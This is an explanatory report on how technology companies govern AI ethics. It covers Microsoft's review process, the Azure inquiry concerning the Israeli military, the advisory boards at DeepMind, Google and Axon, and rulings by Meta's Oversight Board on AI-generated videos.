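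These figures count the cases submitted for review, so they show that employees use the process, but the increase may reflect how much more AI Microsoft now builds. Only a count of refusals, delays and redesigns would show how often reviews change anything. The individual cases Microsoft has described are more informative.

The clearest withdrawal came in June 2022, when Microsoft restricted access to its facial recognition service and removed tools that inferred sensitive attributes from people's faces, including one meant to detect emotions. In a company blog post quoted by Fortune (2022), Sarah Bird, a manager in Microsoft's Azure AI unit, wrote that there was no consensus on what emotions are, and that the link between facial expressions and feelings didn't hold reliably across situations, regions and groups of people. Microsoft said it would also carefully review any other system meant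 to infer emotions, partly through its Sensitive Uses process.

In 2024 Microsoft banned American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. Microsoft also bars police in other countries from using it to identify people in real time through body or dashboard cameras in uncontrolled settings, Biometric Update reported. The decision about traffic stops had thus become close to a general rule, so reviewers no longer have to win the same argument each time a police force asks.

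After most reviews, the product launches under conditions. Copilot Voice, a talking version of Microsoft's chatbot, went through review in 2024. Its developers added a mechanism that blocks speech too different from the available voices, so that the chatbot can't easily imitate a real person. Microsoft also reviewed Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The tool is off by default, and a draft can't enter a patient's record until the radiologist has approved it. By the end of a public trial, radiologists were accepting half the drafts without changes. Microsoft counts this as a success, but a tired radiologist who trusted the tool too much would do the same.

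Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, became generally available in June 2026. After its review and testing, it asks before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission, and it refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance.

These are real restrictions on products, but Microsoft chose which cases to publish. It describes the risks and safeguards, but not what the product team had planned before the review. The Smart Impression team, for example, may always have intended to make radiologists sign off on the drafts.

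### The closure of the Ethics and Society team

Microsoft used to have another group, called Ethics and Society, that worked with designers and engineers while they were still deciding what to build. It created a role-playing game to help them imagine how a product could cause harm. In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated the team during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

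The team had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere and left seven. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the change. He said there was very high pressure from Scott and chief executive Satya Nadella to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. An employee asked Montgomery to reconsider the decision, and he declined.

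Microsoft thanked Ethics and Society for its "trailblazing work" and explained the closure by saying that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. This may well be true, and the growth in reviews since then is consistent with it. Former members of the team thought the closure still left a gap, because the Office wrote rules and the team had helped people apply them to particular designs.

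Members of Microsoft's ethics team warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could hurt artists by copying their styles. They suggested that Microsoft stop users from entering the names of living artists, or set up a marketplace that would show those artists' own work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the memo. The team may have influenced the tool, but other people decided what to do about its warning.

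### Two studies of ethics staff

Two interview studies reported similar experiences across the industry. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. Both studies kept the companies anonymous.

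Ali and colleagues found little open hostility toward ethics workers. Engineers and product managers were mostly agreeable, and one interviewee described colleagues as happy to help. Problems arose when someone had to act on a recommendation. Companies organized their work around launches, so teams were likely to postpone fixes that might delay one. Companies also rewarded people for improving metrics, and prevented harms are hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on to get anything done.

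These workers had no formal authority, so they had to persuade people one at a time, and they took a personal risk whenever they objected too strongly. Ali and colleagues found that this was especially damaging for workers from marginalized groups, whom AI ethics is often supposed to help.

Ahlawat and colleagues looked more closely at how findings turn into decisions. Their interviewees had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring doesn't conflict with the product team's other goals. One company added a fairness metric to its A/B testing system, so every engineer running a test could see it. The person who described this said that getting people to act on the metric was a separate problem.

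Another interviewee, an applied scientist, began working on a major product three months before its launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Formal procedures did help at other companies where every release had to pass a review. Product teams there thought about harms in advance, and some senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked.

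Ethics staff had the most success when they could present a problem as a legal risk or a product defect. Ahlawat and colleagues call this "minimum viable ethics," a play on the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can launch. A chatbot that insults customers is defective, so somebody will probably fix it. That case is harder to make when illustrators lose work to an image generator that does what its users want.

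Both studies explain their findings through *decoupling*, an idea from the sociology of organizations. An organization under outside pressure adopts a policy that makes it look responsible, but its daily work carries on much as before. Ali and colleagues distinguish two forms. In *policy–practice* decoupling, people don't follow the policy. A school principal might announce a new teaching method and never find out that the teachers ignore it. In *means–ends* decoupling, people follow the policy, but it does little to produce the intended result. The teachers use the new method, but the children learn no more than before.

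AI ethics is especially prone to the second form because its results are hard to measure. Microsoft's hundreds of reviews make it unlikely that its policy exists only on paper, but they can't show that its products do less harm.

Both studies have the weaknesses of interviews. Ali's team approached more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of nondisclosure agreements. Ahlawat's team recruited through LinkedIn, personal contacts and recommendations from interviewees. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, although nondisclosure agreements may have deterred some of them. Neither study set out to get the views of the product managers who made the decisions. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. But auditors can be wrong, so it would be unusual for a company to accept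 every recommendation.

### Should product managers decide?

Some ethics staff didn't want the final say. In Ahlawat and colleagues' study, nine of the 26 saw their main contribution as giving product teams good information, and thought they lacked the background to decide on trade-offs themselves. One was the applied scientist who had been told that the findings didn't matter. This person was frustrated when teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, since a model also had to benefit its users and be affordable to run.

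There is a good argument for this, because a product manager has to consider everything about a product, including the people who would lose something useful if it never came out. An ethics specialist who could veto a launch without answering for the consequences might object too often. Specialists also disagree with one another and can be wrong.

The argument works best when the people who bear the risks are also the customers, because a product manager has some reason to keep them happy. It works much less well for a driver whom a police camera misidentifies, since that driver isn't Microsoft's customer and the manager's targets probably don't cover wrongful arrests. Microsoft's system is a reasonable compromise because product teams make most decisions themselves, but other people get involved when the possible harm is serious.

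OpenAI closely followed the pattern described in the two studies when it launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. But its later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a measurement can stop a launch if the company treats it as a condition of release.

The law has changed too. Ahlawat's team expected regulation to give ethics staff more influence, and Microsoft says it analyzed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws when it rewrote its Standard over the past year. That should help with issues the laws cover, but it probably won't do much for the illustrators.

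### The 2025 inquiry into the Israeli military's use of Azure

The ethics workers in these studies usually knew what was wrong but couldn't get it fixed. By contrast, Microsoft's leaders had the authority to cut off a customer in 2025, but their first review didn't find a reason to.

Early that year, The Guardian and the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had sharply increased its use of Microsoft's cloud and AI services after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Employees protested, and Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to help establish the facts. On May 15 Microsoft said it had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, and had found no evidence to date that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service.

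Microsoft included a large qualification in the same statement, saying it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

On August 6 The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped officers prepare airstrikes.

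Nine days later Microsoft announced another review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. Microsoft acknowledged that its terms prohibited customers from storing data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. Members of No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, set up a camp at Microsoft's headquarters and later occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired four employees within days of the occupation.

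On September 25 Smith told staff that the ongoing review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's story, including the military's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the defense ministry. It continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

Privacy partly explains the two results. Microsoft promises not to look at what its customers store, and Smith said it had kept that promise in both reviews. A reviewer could therefore know that a military unit was renting an enormous amount of storage without knowing that the storage was full of phone calls. The journalists had sources inside the unit, and Smith thanked The Guardian for reporting information that Microsoft could not get itself.

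But privacy can't be the whole explanation, because the evidence Smith cited in September came from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and employees' messages, and some of those records must have existed in May. The earlier reviewers had been asking whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza, which is very hard to establish from financial records. Once the journalists had named a unit, a country and a type of data, the lawyers knew what to look for. The earlier reviewers also relied on what employees chose to tell them, and The Guardian reported that some executives worried that staff in Israel had not been fully open about what they knew.

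The Sensitive Uses process might not have caught this either. It covers the purposes of AI systems, and a storage contract isn't obviously an AI system. An annual check doesn't help much if the customer starts using an ordinary service in a new way that nobody at Microsoft can see, or if the employees who can see it have reasons not to report it.

The second review clearly changed a decision, and Microsoft lost some business with an important customer as a result. Its effect on surveillance is less clear, because the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data center within days of the August story and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. It is also impossible to separate the effect of the lawyers from that of the journalists and protesters. The journalists probably mattered most, because they supplied the facts that the May review had lacked.

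In November 2025 Smith announced that employees could use Microsoft's internal reporting portal to raise concerns about how customers were using its technology, and that the company would examine human rights more closely before signing some contracts. Microsoft already had an anonymous reporting channel, but the new option makes it clearer that employees can report a customer's conduct. They still have to know about the conduct and be willing to report it, a few months after colleagues lost their jobs over the same subject.

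## Advisory boards at Google and Axon

Microsoft's reviewers are employees, and in 2025 the company learned from journalists what one of its customers was doing. Google and Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, have both tried bringing in outside experts. Their three best-known outside boards were advisory, and all three have closed.

### DeepMind's ethics board and health panel

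When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. Very little is known about what became of it. Four years later, neither company would name the board's members, according to *What is an AI ethics board?* (2018), a guide by the law firm CMS that relied on Wikipedia for this. A secret board may give good advice, but outsiders can't tell whether the company listened to it.

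DeepMind launched its health business, DeepMind Health, in February 2016. Its main product was Streams, an app that alerted doctors and nurses when blood tests suggested that a hospital patient had a kidney injury. A panel of nine outsiders, led by the former member of Parliament Julian Huppert, reviewed the business.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had unusual freedom. According to its first annual report (2017), members signed no nondisclosure agreements and could talk to the press whenever they liked. They set their own agenda and had £50,000 a year to spend on staff and outside experts, whom they could hire without DeepMind's approval. Their only obligation was to publish a report every year. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote in the first report that the company needed people "to yell at us," and admitted that its lawyers had needed some convincing.

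The panel made good use of the money. It commissioned a security review that found some minor weaknesses, which DeepMind dealt with. It also recommended that DeepMind publish its future contracts with public bodies, and DeepMind put its next two hospital agreements on its website.

The panel was less help with the biggest controversy, which involved work DeepMind had begun with a London hospital trust, the Royal Free, in 2015, before the panel existed. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law when it gave DeepMind patients' details to test Streams. Quartz reported that the data covered 1.6 million patients. The panel had commissioned its own legal opinion, which matched the regulator's view of DeepMind's legal role. Quartz also reported that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data.

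DeepMind Health had made promises that went beyond what the law required. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked what would happen to them if a new chief executive arrived or if Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave different orders: "could this all be ended?" It urged DeepMind to find ways of making the promises last. The report also describes new rules for the panel. Members would receive £6,157 a year and would give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new appointments. The payment is reasonable, and so is giving DeepMind a chance to reply, but control over appointments gave the company a way to choose gentler critics.

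Months later, in November 2018, Google announced that it was moving the Streams team into a new health division of its own. The move ended the panel, which had money, information and freedom to speak, but no right to continue operating.

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure that would give the whole company more lasting protection. They wanted this partly because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks that year.

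Google DeepMind, Google's combined AI division, relies on internal councils instead. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews models against Google's AI principles and recommends whether to develop or release them, and on what conditions. A separate AGI Safety Council works on extreme risks from future systems that could match people at most kinds of thinking. Like Microsoft's review bodies, both councils are internal, so Google can reorganize or close them as it likes.

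### Google's council of 2019

In June 2018 Google published a set of AI principles, and the following March it recruited eight outsiders to help apply them. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). He wrote that it would consider some of the company's hardest questions, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council would meet four times in 2019, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

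The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. Two other appointments were controversial. Dyan Gibbens ran Trumbull, a company that developed autonomous systems for the defense industry, and MIT Technology Review pointed out that thousands of Google employees had recently protested against supplying the US Air Force with AI for drone imagery. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Fortune (2019) reported that on April 1 a group of employees published an open letter calling for her removal over views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant."

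Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had already said he would not serve. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed the petition against James, according to Common Dreams (2019). Google closed the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it and before it had ever met. The company said the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment.

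The choice of James was only part of the failure. There was a case for including conservatives, since Google's products affect them too and a panel of like-minded people tends to miss things. But the employees objected to her views about particular groups of people, and a council on fairness would have had to consider how Google's systems treated those same groups. Google could have found a conservative whose views didn't raise this objection, and it could have asked its staff or the other members before announcing anyone.

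Better appointments would probably have saved the council without making it effective. Its eight members had other jobs and were supposed to advise one of the world's largest companies on its most difficult ethical problems in four meetings. In his announcement, Walker did not promise them access to internal documents or a look at products before launch, and he didn't commit Google to answering their advice. The announcement also included no way to challenge an appointment, so people who objected had to do it in public.

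Axon's experience suggests that a board can survive a hostile reception. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that when Axon announced its ethics board in April 2018, 42 civil rights, technology and privacy groups criticized the company's plans in an open letter. The groups thought the board had too few people from the communities that police watch most closely. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited to join declined. The board went ahead, printed the letter in its first report, and agreed that its membership was not diverse enough. It also began proposing and voting on new members.

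### How Axon's board worked

Axon's board is the best documented of the three, because it published detailed reports and most of its members later explained publicly why they had left. Its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes eleven members, including computer scientists, lawyers, former police chiefs and Miles Brundage, who later led policy research at OpenAI. Their job was to advise the company on new technology, not to approve products.

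Each member of Axon's board could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. The meetings usually lasted two days, and Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, regularly attended. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school, to organize the board's work and help write the report. The center's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board.

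Axon promised the board, and stated publicly, that members could discuss the pros and cons of any technology that raised substantial ethical risks before it launched a product. It also promised to explain how its algorithms worked and what data it had trained them on. One board member served as an ombudsperson, and Axon's employees could take their concerns to that person.

In return, members signed limited nondisclosure agreements. They could speak freely about a technology once Axon had made it public, but had to keep quiet about anything still in development. The agreements helped them get candid answers from engineers, and as of 2019 Axon had never refused them information they asked for. The agreements also prevented them from warning the public about a product during development, when a warning would be most useful.

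The board also had practical problems. Axon tried to tell it everything, so presentations took up much of the first meetings and left little time for discussion. Once, members learned about a product shortly before they were due to discuss it. Axon then began sending short videos in advance and scheduling meetings around its development work. The board came to think it had the most influence before engineers had designed anything, when changes were still easy to make.

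### The advice on face recognition

In 2018 Smith said that Axon was not developing face recognition but had it "under active consideration." Body cameras were getting cheaper, and Axon was making more of its money from software subscriptions. Real-time face recognition could have helped it sell those subscriptions, according to MPR News (2018).

The board spent more time on this subject than on any other. It examined three uses it thought might be relatively uncontroversial: identifying drivers who had forgotten their licenses, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting a few people on a "most wanted" list. All three proved complicated. For example, a driver who agrees to a face scan may not feel free to refuse a police officer, and a list of wanted people could grow to include the huge number of Americans with outstanding warrants for minor offenses.

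Members were also wary of claims that face recognition was 99% accurate. Such figures depend on lighting, distance and camera movement, all of which are problems for police body cameras. A system can match a stranger to a wanted person (a false positive) or miss the wanted person (a false negative), and reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. A few false positives may be acceptable in a search for a lost person with dementia, but in a search for a violent suspect, a false positive could send an armed officer who expects a fight toward an innocent person. Both kinds of error were more common for women, young people and people of color.

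In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products at all, either for the cameras or for its online evidence system. Axon replied publicly on June 27 that it would "not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time," as Complex reported.

This was a real concession by the leading maker of body cameras, but it was narrower than the request because it covered only selling face matching on body cameras, not developing it. It also required little change from Axon at the time. Axon had told the board that nobody at the company was working on putting face matching into a product, and its cameras' batteries could not have supported continuous scanning through a whole shift.

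The decision lasted about six years. In December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025). Biometric Update reported that it was the first trial of Axon's system anywhere and involved up to 50 officers. Alberta's privacy commissioner said the police had failed to get approval. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch, according to Daily Excelsior's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Friedman, by then a former chair of the board, objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert review.

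Axon did not strictly break its promise, because both the promise and the board's advice allowed for better technology. But the board had intended to judge for itself whether the technology had become accurate and fair enough, and the board no longer existed by 2025. The practical obstacles are also shrinking. In October 2026 Axon announced a camera with a better battery and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models.

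### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire from a distance. Nine former members describe what happened next in *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a report written with the Policing Project.

The board ruled out some uses almost immediately, including crowd control at protests, and concentrated on the most persuasive one, which was stopping an armed person. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers in that situation often use a gun instead. A drone might let them stop the person without killing anyone or getting close.

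Members then designed the safest trial they could think of. A human would have to decide on every shot, and a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon first. Officers would be at the scene. The local legislature would have to authorize the program, and the police would publish a report and video each time they used the drone. Axon would be able to disable the weapon if a department misused it.

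Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce police violence. Only three studies gave much evidence about cause and effect, and their results conflicted. In one, Chicago officers used force 10% more often after getting Tasers and did not shoot fewer people, although the use of force fell after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found that force was 23% more common on shifts with Taser-equipped officers, but the researchers hadn't chosen those officers at random. In the third, officers in Las Vegas used Tasers instead of more serious force, but only in a training exercise where nobody was in danger.

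After more than a year of work, the board voted 8 to 4 against the trial. The four dissenters pointed out that American police had shot and killed more than 1,000 people in the past year, and they thought a tightly controlled trial in a few cities was worth the risk. The majority took the possible benefit seriously but doubted the controls would hold. The trial assumed an ideal police department, and the United States has some 18,000 departments of very uneven quality. Officers who lose their jobs for misconduct often find work at another department. In any given year, nearly 1,100 officers working in Florida had previously been fired by a department.

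The two sides disagreed mainly about whether they were voting on the trial alone or also on the sales that could follow. The trial itself was cautious and might have been informative. But a successful trial would have led to wider sales, and competitors might have copied the weapon without the safeguards. An ethics board that has no control over later sales has good reason to worry about them before a trial begins.

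On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. It suggested keeping the drones in school ceilings and having a remote operator launch them with help from a network of cameras. Less than three weeks had passed since the vote, and the board had not yet explained its reasons to the company. Axon told the board shortly before making the announcement, and members pleaded with the company to wait.

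They had discussed school shootings only briefly and had never evaluated the idea. Many thought it wouldn't work, since mass shooters often wear body armor and a drone would need a way through closed doors. They had also warned Axon for years against constant surveillance, which the plan would bring into schools.

On June 6, nine of the twelve members resigned. Only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine had voted for it. They objected to how Axon had treated the board as well as to armed drones. In the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always understood their role was advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that this time the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them. They had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner."

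Smith denied exploiting the shootings. He said the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). That would be a fair reason to publish an idea early and invite criticism, but it doesn't explain the hurry. Friedman asked, "What's the emergency?" in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, and pointed out that Axon was at least a couple of years from having anything usable. Smith regretted that members had left before Axon could answer their technical questions.

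Axon paused the project, and the board disbanded soon afterwards. But by January 2023 Smith was talking about engaging with teachers and policymakers on armed drones, and later that year Axon bought a military drone maker, The Markup (2023) reported. Drones have since become an important business for Axon. In November 2026 it agreed to a $1.2 billion deal to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada, according to Roebuck (2026), in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*. Axon promotes those drones as a way to respond to emergencies faster, a very different use from firing Tasers in schools.

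Axon also created the Ethics and Equity Advisory Committee in 2022, made up of community leaders and academics who work with communities. This partly addresses the civil rights groups' complaint about the old board. The committee was still active in 2024, according to Axon (2024), but it too can only advise.

### Which advice Axon followed

The resigning members listed several successes as well as the final failure. The table compares some of their advice by what it would have cost Axon and how much the public knew when Axon decided.

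| Advice | Cost to Axon | Publicity | What Axon did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train employees to recognize unconscious bias | Small | Private at first | Provided the training |
| Don't develop face matching | A possible source of revenue, but no current product | Published report | Agreed not to sell it on body cameras "at this time" |
| Don't run the Taser drone trial | A new kind of weapon that Smith strongly supported | Private vote, with a public report to follow | Announced a broader project, then paused it |
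| Consult the board before deciding on risky products | Some delay | Published promise | Announced the school drones without a proper review |

How much Axon had to give up explains a good deal of this. It accepted advice that was easy to follow or that concerned a product it wasn't building, and ignored advice against something its chief executive badly wanted. The best counterexample is a new tool for collecting data from social media, which Axon withdrew after the board objected. The tool was an actual product, though the board members don't say how much Axon expected to earn from it.

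Publicity may have mattered as well. Axon knew that its answer on face recognition would appear alongside a critical report and a letter from 42 organizations. Axon had agreed that the board would publish a report on the trial, but the members had barely started writing it when the company announced the school drones. The four cases don't show how much each factor mattered, because the face recognition advice was both cheaper to follow and more public than the drone advice.

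The broken promise to consult doesn't fit either explanation very well. The promise was public, and a few months' delay would have made little difference when the drone was years away. But the country was talking about school shootings in June 2022, and a proposal to stop them would have attracted much less attention in October, which may have felt like a large loss to a company with an idea to promote.

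### Is an advisory board just decoration?

The pessimistic view is that advisory boards are another case of decoupling, improving a company's image without affecting its decisions. The Taser drone is strong evidence for this. Axon had a capable board that met regularly, received good information and spent a year on one question, and Axon went against its answer less than three weeks later. DeepMind's health panel had even more freedom, but it ended when Google reorganized the business.

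Still, the boards were more than decoration. Axon withdrew a product and DeepMind published contracts after their boards asked them to. The boards also produced reports that other people could use and that a company couldn't easily withdraw, even if it ignored them. Friedman and colleagues' account of the arguments for and against armed police drones would help any city council voting on them, and critics of the Edmonton trial quoted the board's 2019 findings against Axon.

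On an optimistic view, advisory board members can influence a company through publicity and resignation. Axon paused the project within days of announcing it, as the members were leaving. Reporters were already asking hard questions about Tasers in schools, so the resignations may not have been decisive, but nine experts saying they had lost faith in the company surely made it harder to continue.

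Board members can resign only once. Resigning got the members a pause rather than a cancellation, and they could no longer see what Axon was planning next. When the company returned to face recognition three years later, Friedman had to criticize it from outside. Threatening to resign could be more useful than resigning, because a company can respond to a threat before it has committed itself in public. Neither the statement nor the later report mentions such a threat before June 2, so Axon's leaders may not have realized how many members they were about to lose.

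How well a threat works also depends on how much the company needs the people making it. Google closed its council after a petition by employees, whom it needed to build its products. Axon needed its board mainly for credibility, which matters to a company that sells to public agencies. But by 2022 Axon evidently thought it could manage with less credibility.

Boards like these would have more influence if they could publish their advice before the company acted. Axon's board members saw products early but had to keep quiet about them, while DeepMind's reviewers could speak publicly with a few days' notice. A board with both early access and the freedom to speak would be stronger than either, but a company that expected its board to publish everything might well stop showing it unfinished products.

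## Meta's Oversight Board

Google and Axon were free to ignore or close their outside boards. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and also develops AI models, has promised to obey its Oversight Board, but only on whether particular posts should stay up. That is very different from deciding whether to release a model. But no other large AI developer has bound itself to such an elaborate outside body, and the board's rulings and Meta's replies are both public, so outsiders can follow what happens after a ruling.

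### How the board works

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the board in 2018, after a scandal over users' personal data and the company's failure to deal with hate speech during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. The board chose its first cases in October 2020, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, its account of its first five years.

Meta pays the members indirectly. It puts money into a trust, whose trustees it appointed, and the trust funds a separate company that holds the members' contracts. Meta contributed $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million. According to the Oversight Board, Meta can't take this money back, and the trust can spend it only on the board. Meta added $30 million in 2024.

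The board had 20 members in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026). They serve fixed terms, and Meta says it can't fire them. Meta also bars its current and former employees, and the spouses of current ones, from joining. The trustees formally appoint the members, so Meta has less control over who joins than DeepMind eventually had over its health panel.

Users who disagree with Meta's decision about a post can appeal to the board once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, only eight of them from Meta, and issued 65 decisions. With about one decision for every 8,600 appeals, the board can't be a practical remedy for most users. It looks for cases that reveal a wider problem, guided by priorities such as armed conflict and AI. It is also more likely to hear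 about some problems than others, since a third of the appeals came from the United States and Canada and 3% from sub-Saharan Africa.

Of the 65 decisions, 32 were standard rulings after a full review, and two were expedited rulings, which the board issues within 30 days of accepting a case. The other 31 were summary decisions, which the board issues when Meta reverses its original decision after learning that the board has picked the case. The annual report doesn't give the share of all rulings that went against Meta, but these reversals alone make up nearly half of the total. It seems that the board often only has to get somebody at Meta to look again. The board deliberately picks difficult or suspicious cases, so this doesn't show that Meta gets half its decisions wrong.

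Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law, according to the board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). The board also recommends changes to Meta's rules and systems and sometimes publishes a longer advisory opinion on a policy. Meta must respond publicly to recommendations within 60 days but can refuse them.

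The board says Meta has kept both promises. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law journal article, describes the board as "a made-up body that exists at the whim of its creator" and says its rulings technically bind no one. These views are compatible. Meta has obeyed the board for five years, but it created the arrangement voluntarily, and no state has given the board authority to enforce its rulings.

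### A fake video of Haifa

On June 15, 2025, two days after Israel attacked Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news outlet posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings with the words "Live now – Haifa." Unrealistic white birds flew through the scene. The person who posted the video was in the Philippines. The page had 161,000 followers, and the video got more than 700,000 views.

The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* describes how Meta's checks failed. On the day the video was posted, software flagged it for outside fact-checkers, who had more flagged posts than they could review and never got to it. Six users reported the video nine times in total, but Meta's systems never sent it to a human reviewer. One of the six eventually appealed to the board, complaining that Meta allowed "terrorism acts" on its platform. The complaint did not clearly indicate that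 this user knew the video was fake.

The board took the case on November 18, according to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025). Meta defended leaving the video up because it removes misinformation only when the content is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with politics. Meta also defended not labeling the video. It adds its ordinary "AI Info" label automatically to still images, but for video it relies on users to disclose that they used AI, and someone running a fake news page is unlikely to do so. Two stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI," require a decision by Meta's in-house policy staff. The staff saw the video only after the board had picked the case, and decided it was too late for a label to matter.

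The board then asked who was behind the page. Meta investigated, found fake identities and attempts to inflate engagement, and permanently disabled three accounts. This removed the video and the page, which had been eligible to earn money from its audience.

On March 10, 2026, almost nine months after the post, the board ruled that Meta should have given the video a "High Risk AI" label. By then the post was gone, so the board's questions had more effect on the video than its binding ruling could. The ruling also covered only that post, although the board's staff had found several other unlabeled versions circulating weeks after the first.

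The seven recommendations that came with the ruling therefore mattered more. WITNESS, a human rights group that had submitted comments on the case, said Meta's response to them would determine whether the ruling had any real impact. The response came on May 8, and Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026) lists the results:

| Recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Write separate rules for AI-generated content | No further action |
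| Look for dangerous misinformation in crises without waiting for outside partners | Already does this |
| Show users where content came from | Implementing in part |
| Invest in better detection tools | Implementing in part |
| Put watermarks and information about origin on the output of Meta's own AI tools | Implementing in part |
| Use the "High Risk" labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |
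| Explain the penalties for not disclosing AI use | Assessing feasibility |

Khaled Mansour, one of the board's co-chairs, wrote in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that partial implementation was "not good enough" and that Meta had been assessing a few earlier recommendations for more than two years. On the recommendation that Meta says it already follows, he pointed out that the company draws up lists of harmful false claims before critical events. That helps with an election, whose date is known in advance, but much less with a war.

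The board ruled on deepfakes again in September 2026, ordering Meta to remove a fake video of a British local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). The board found Meta's overall approach to deepfakes inadequate, according to Bell's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (2026).

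Still, the Haifa case led to the closure of an abusive page and three partial commitments from Meta. It also added to public knowledge of Meta's three labels, which only the board's rulings describe publicly in detail. An earlier ruling revealed that the automatic label works only on still images.

### Counting the recommendations

By August 2025 the board had made 317 recommendations. The annual report's headline figure of 74% combines recommendations that Meta has implemented, those it is working on, and those it says it already follows, so the share it has implemented is smaller.

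| Status in August 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence shows that Meta did it | 60 | 19% |
| Published evidence shows that Meta did part of it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it did it or already does it, but published no evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta left it out or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

The first four rows add up to 77%, slightly more than the headline figure. Only the first two rows, about a third of the total, are changes that outsiders can verify. The last row exists partly because, in some early cases, Meta answered a slightly different recommendation from the one the board had made.

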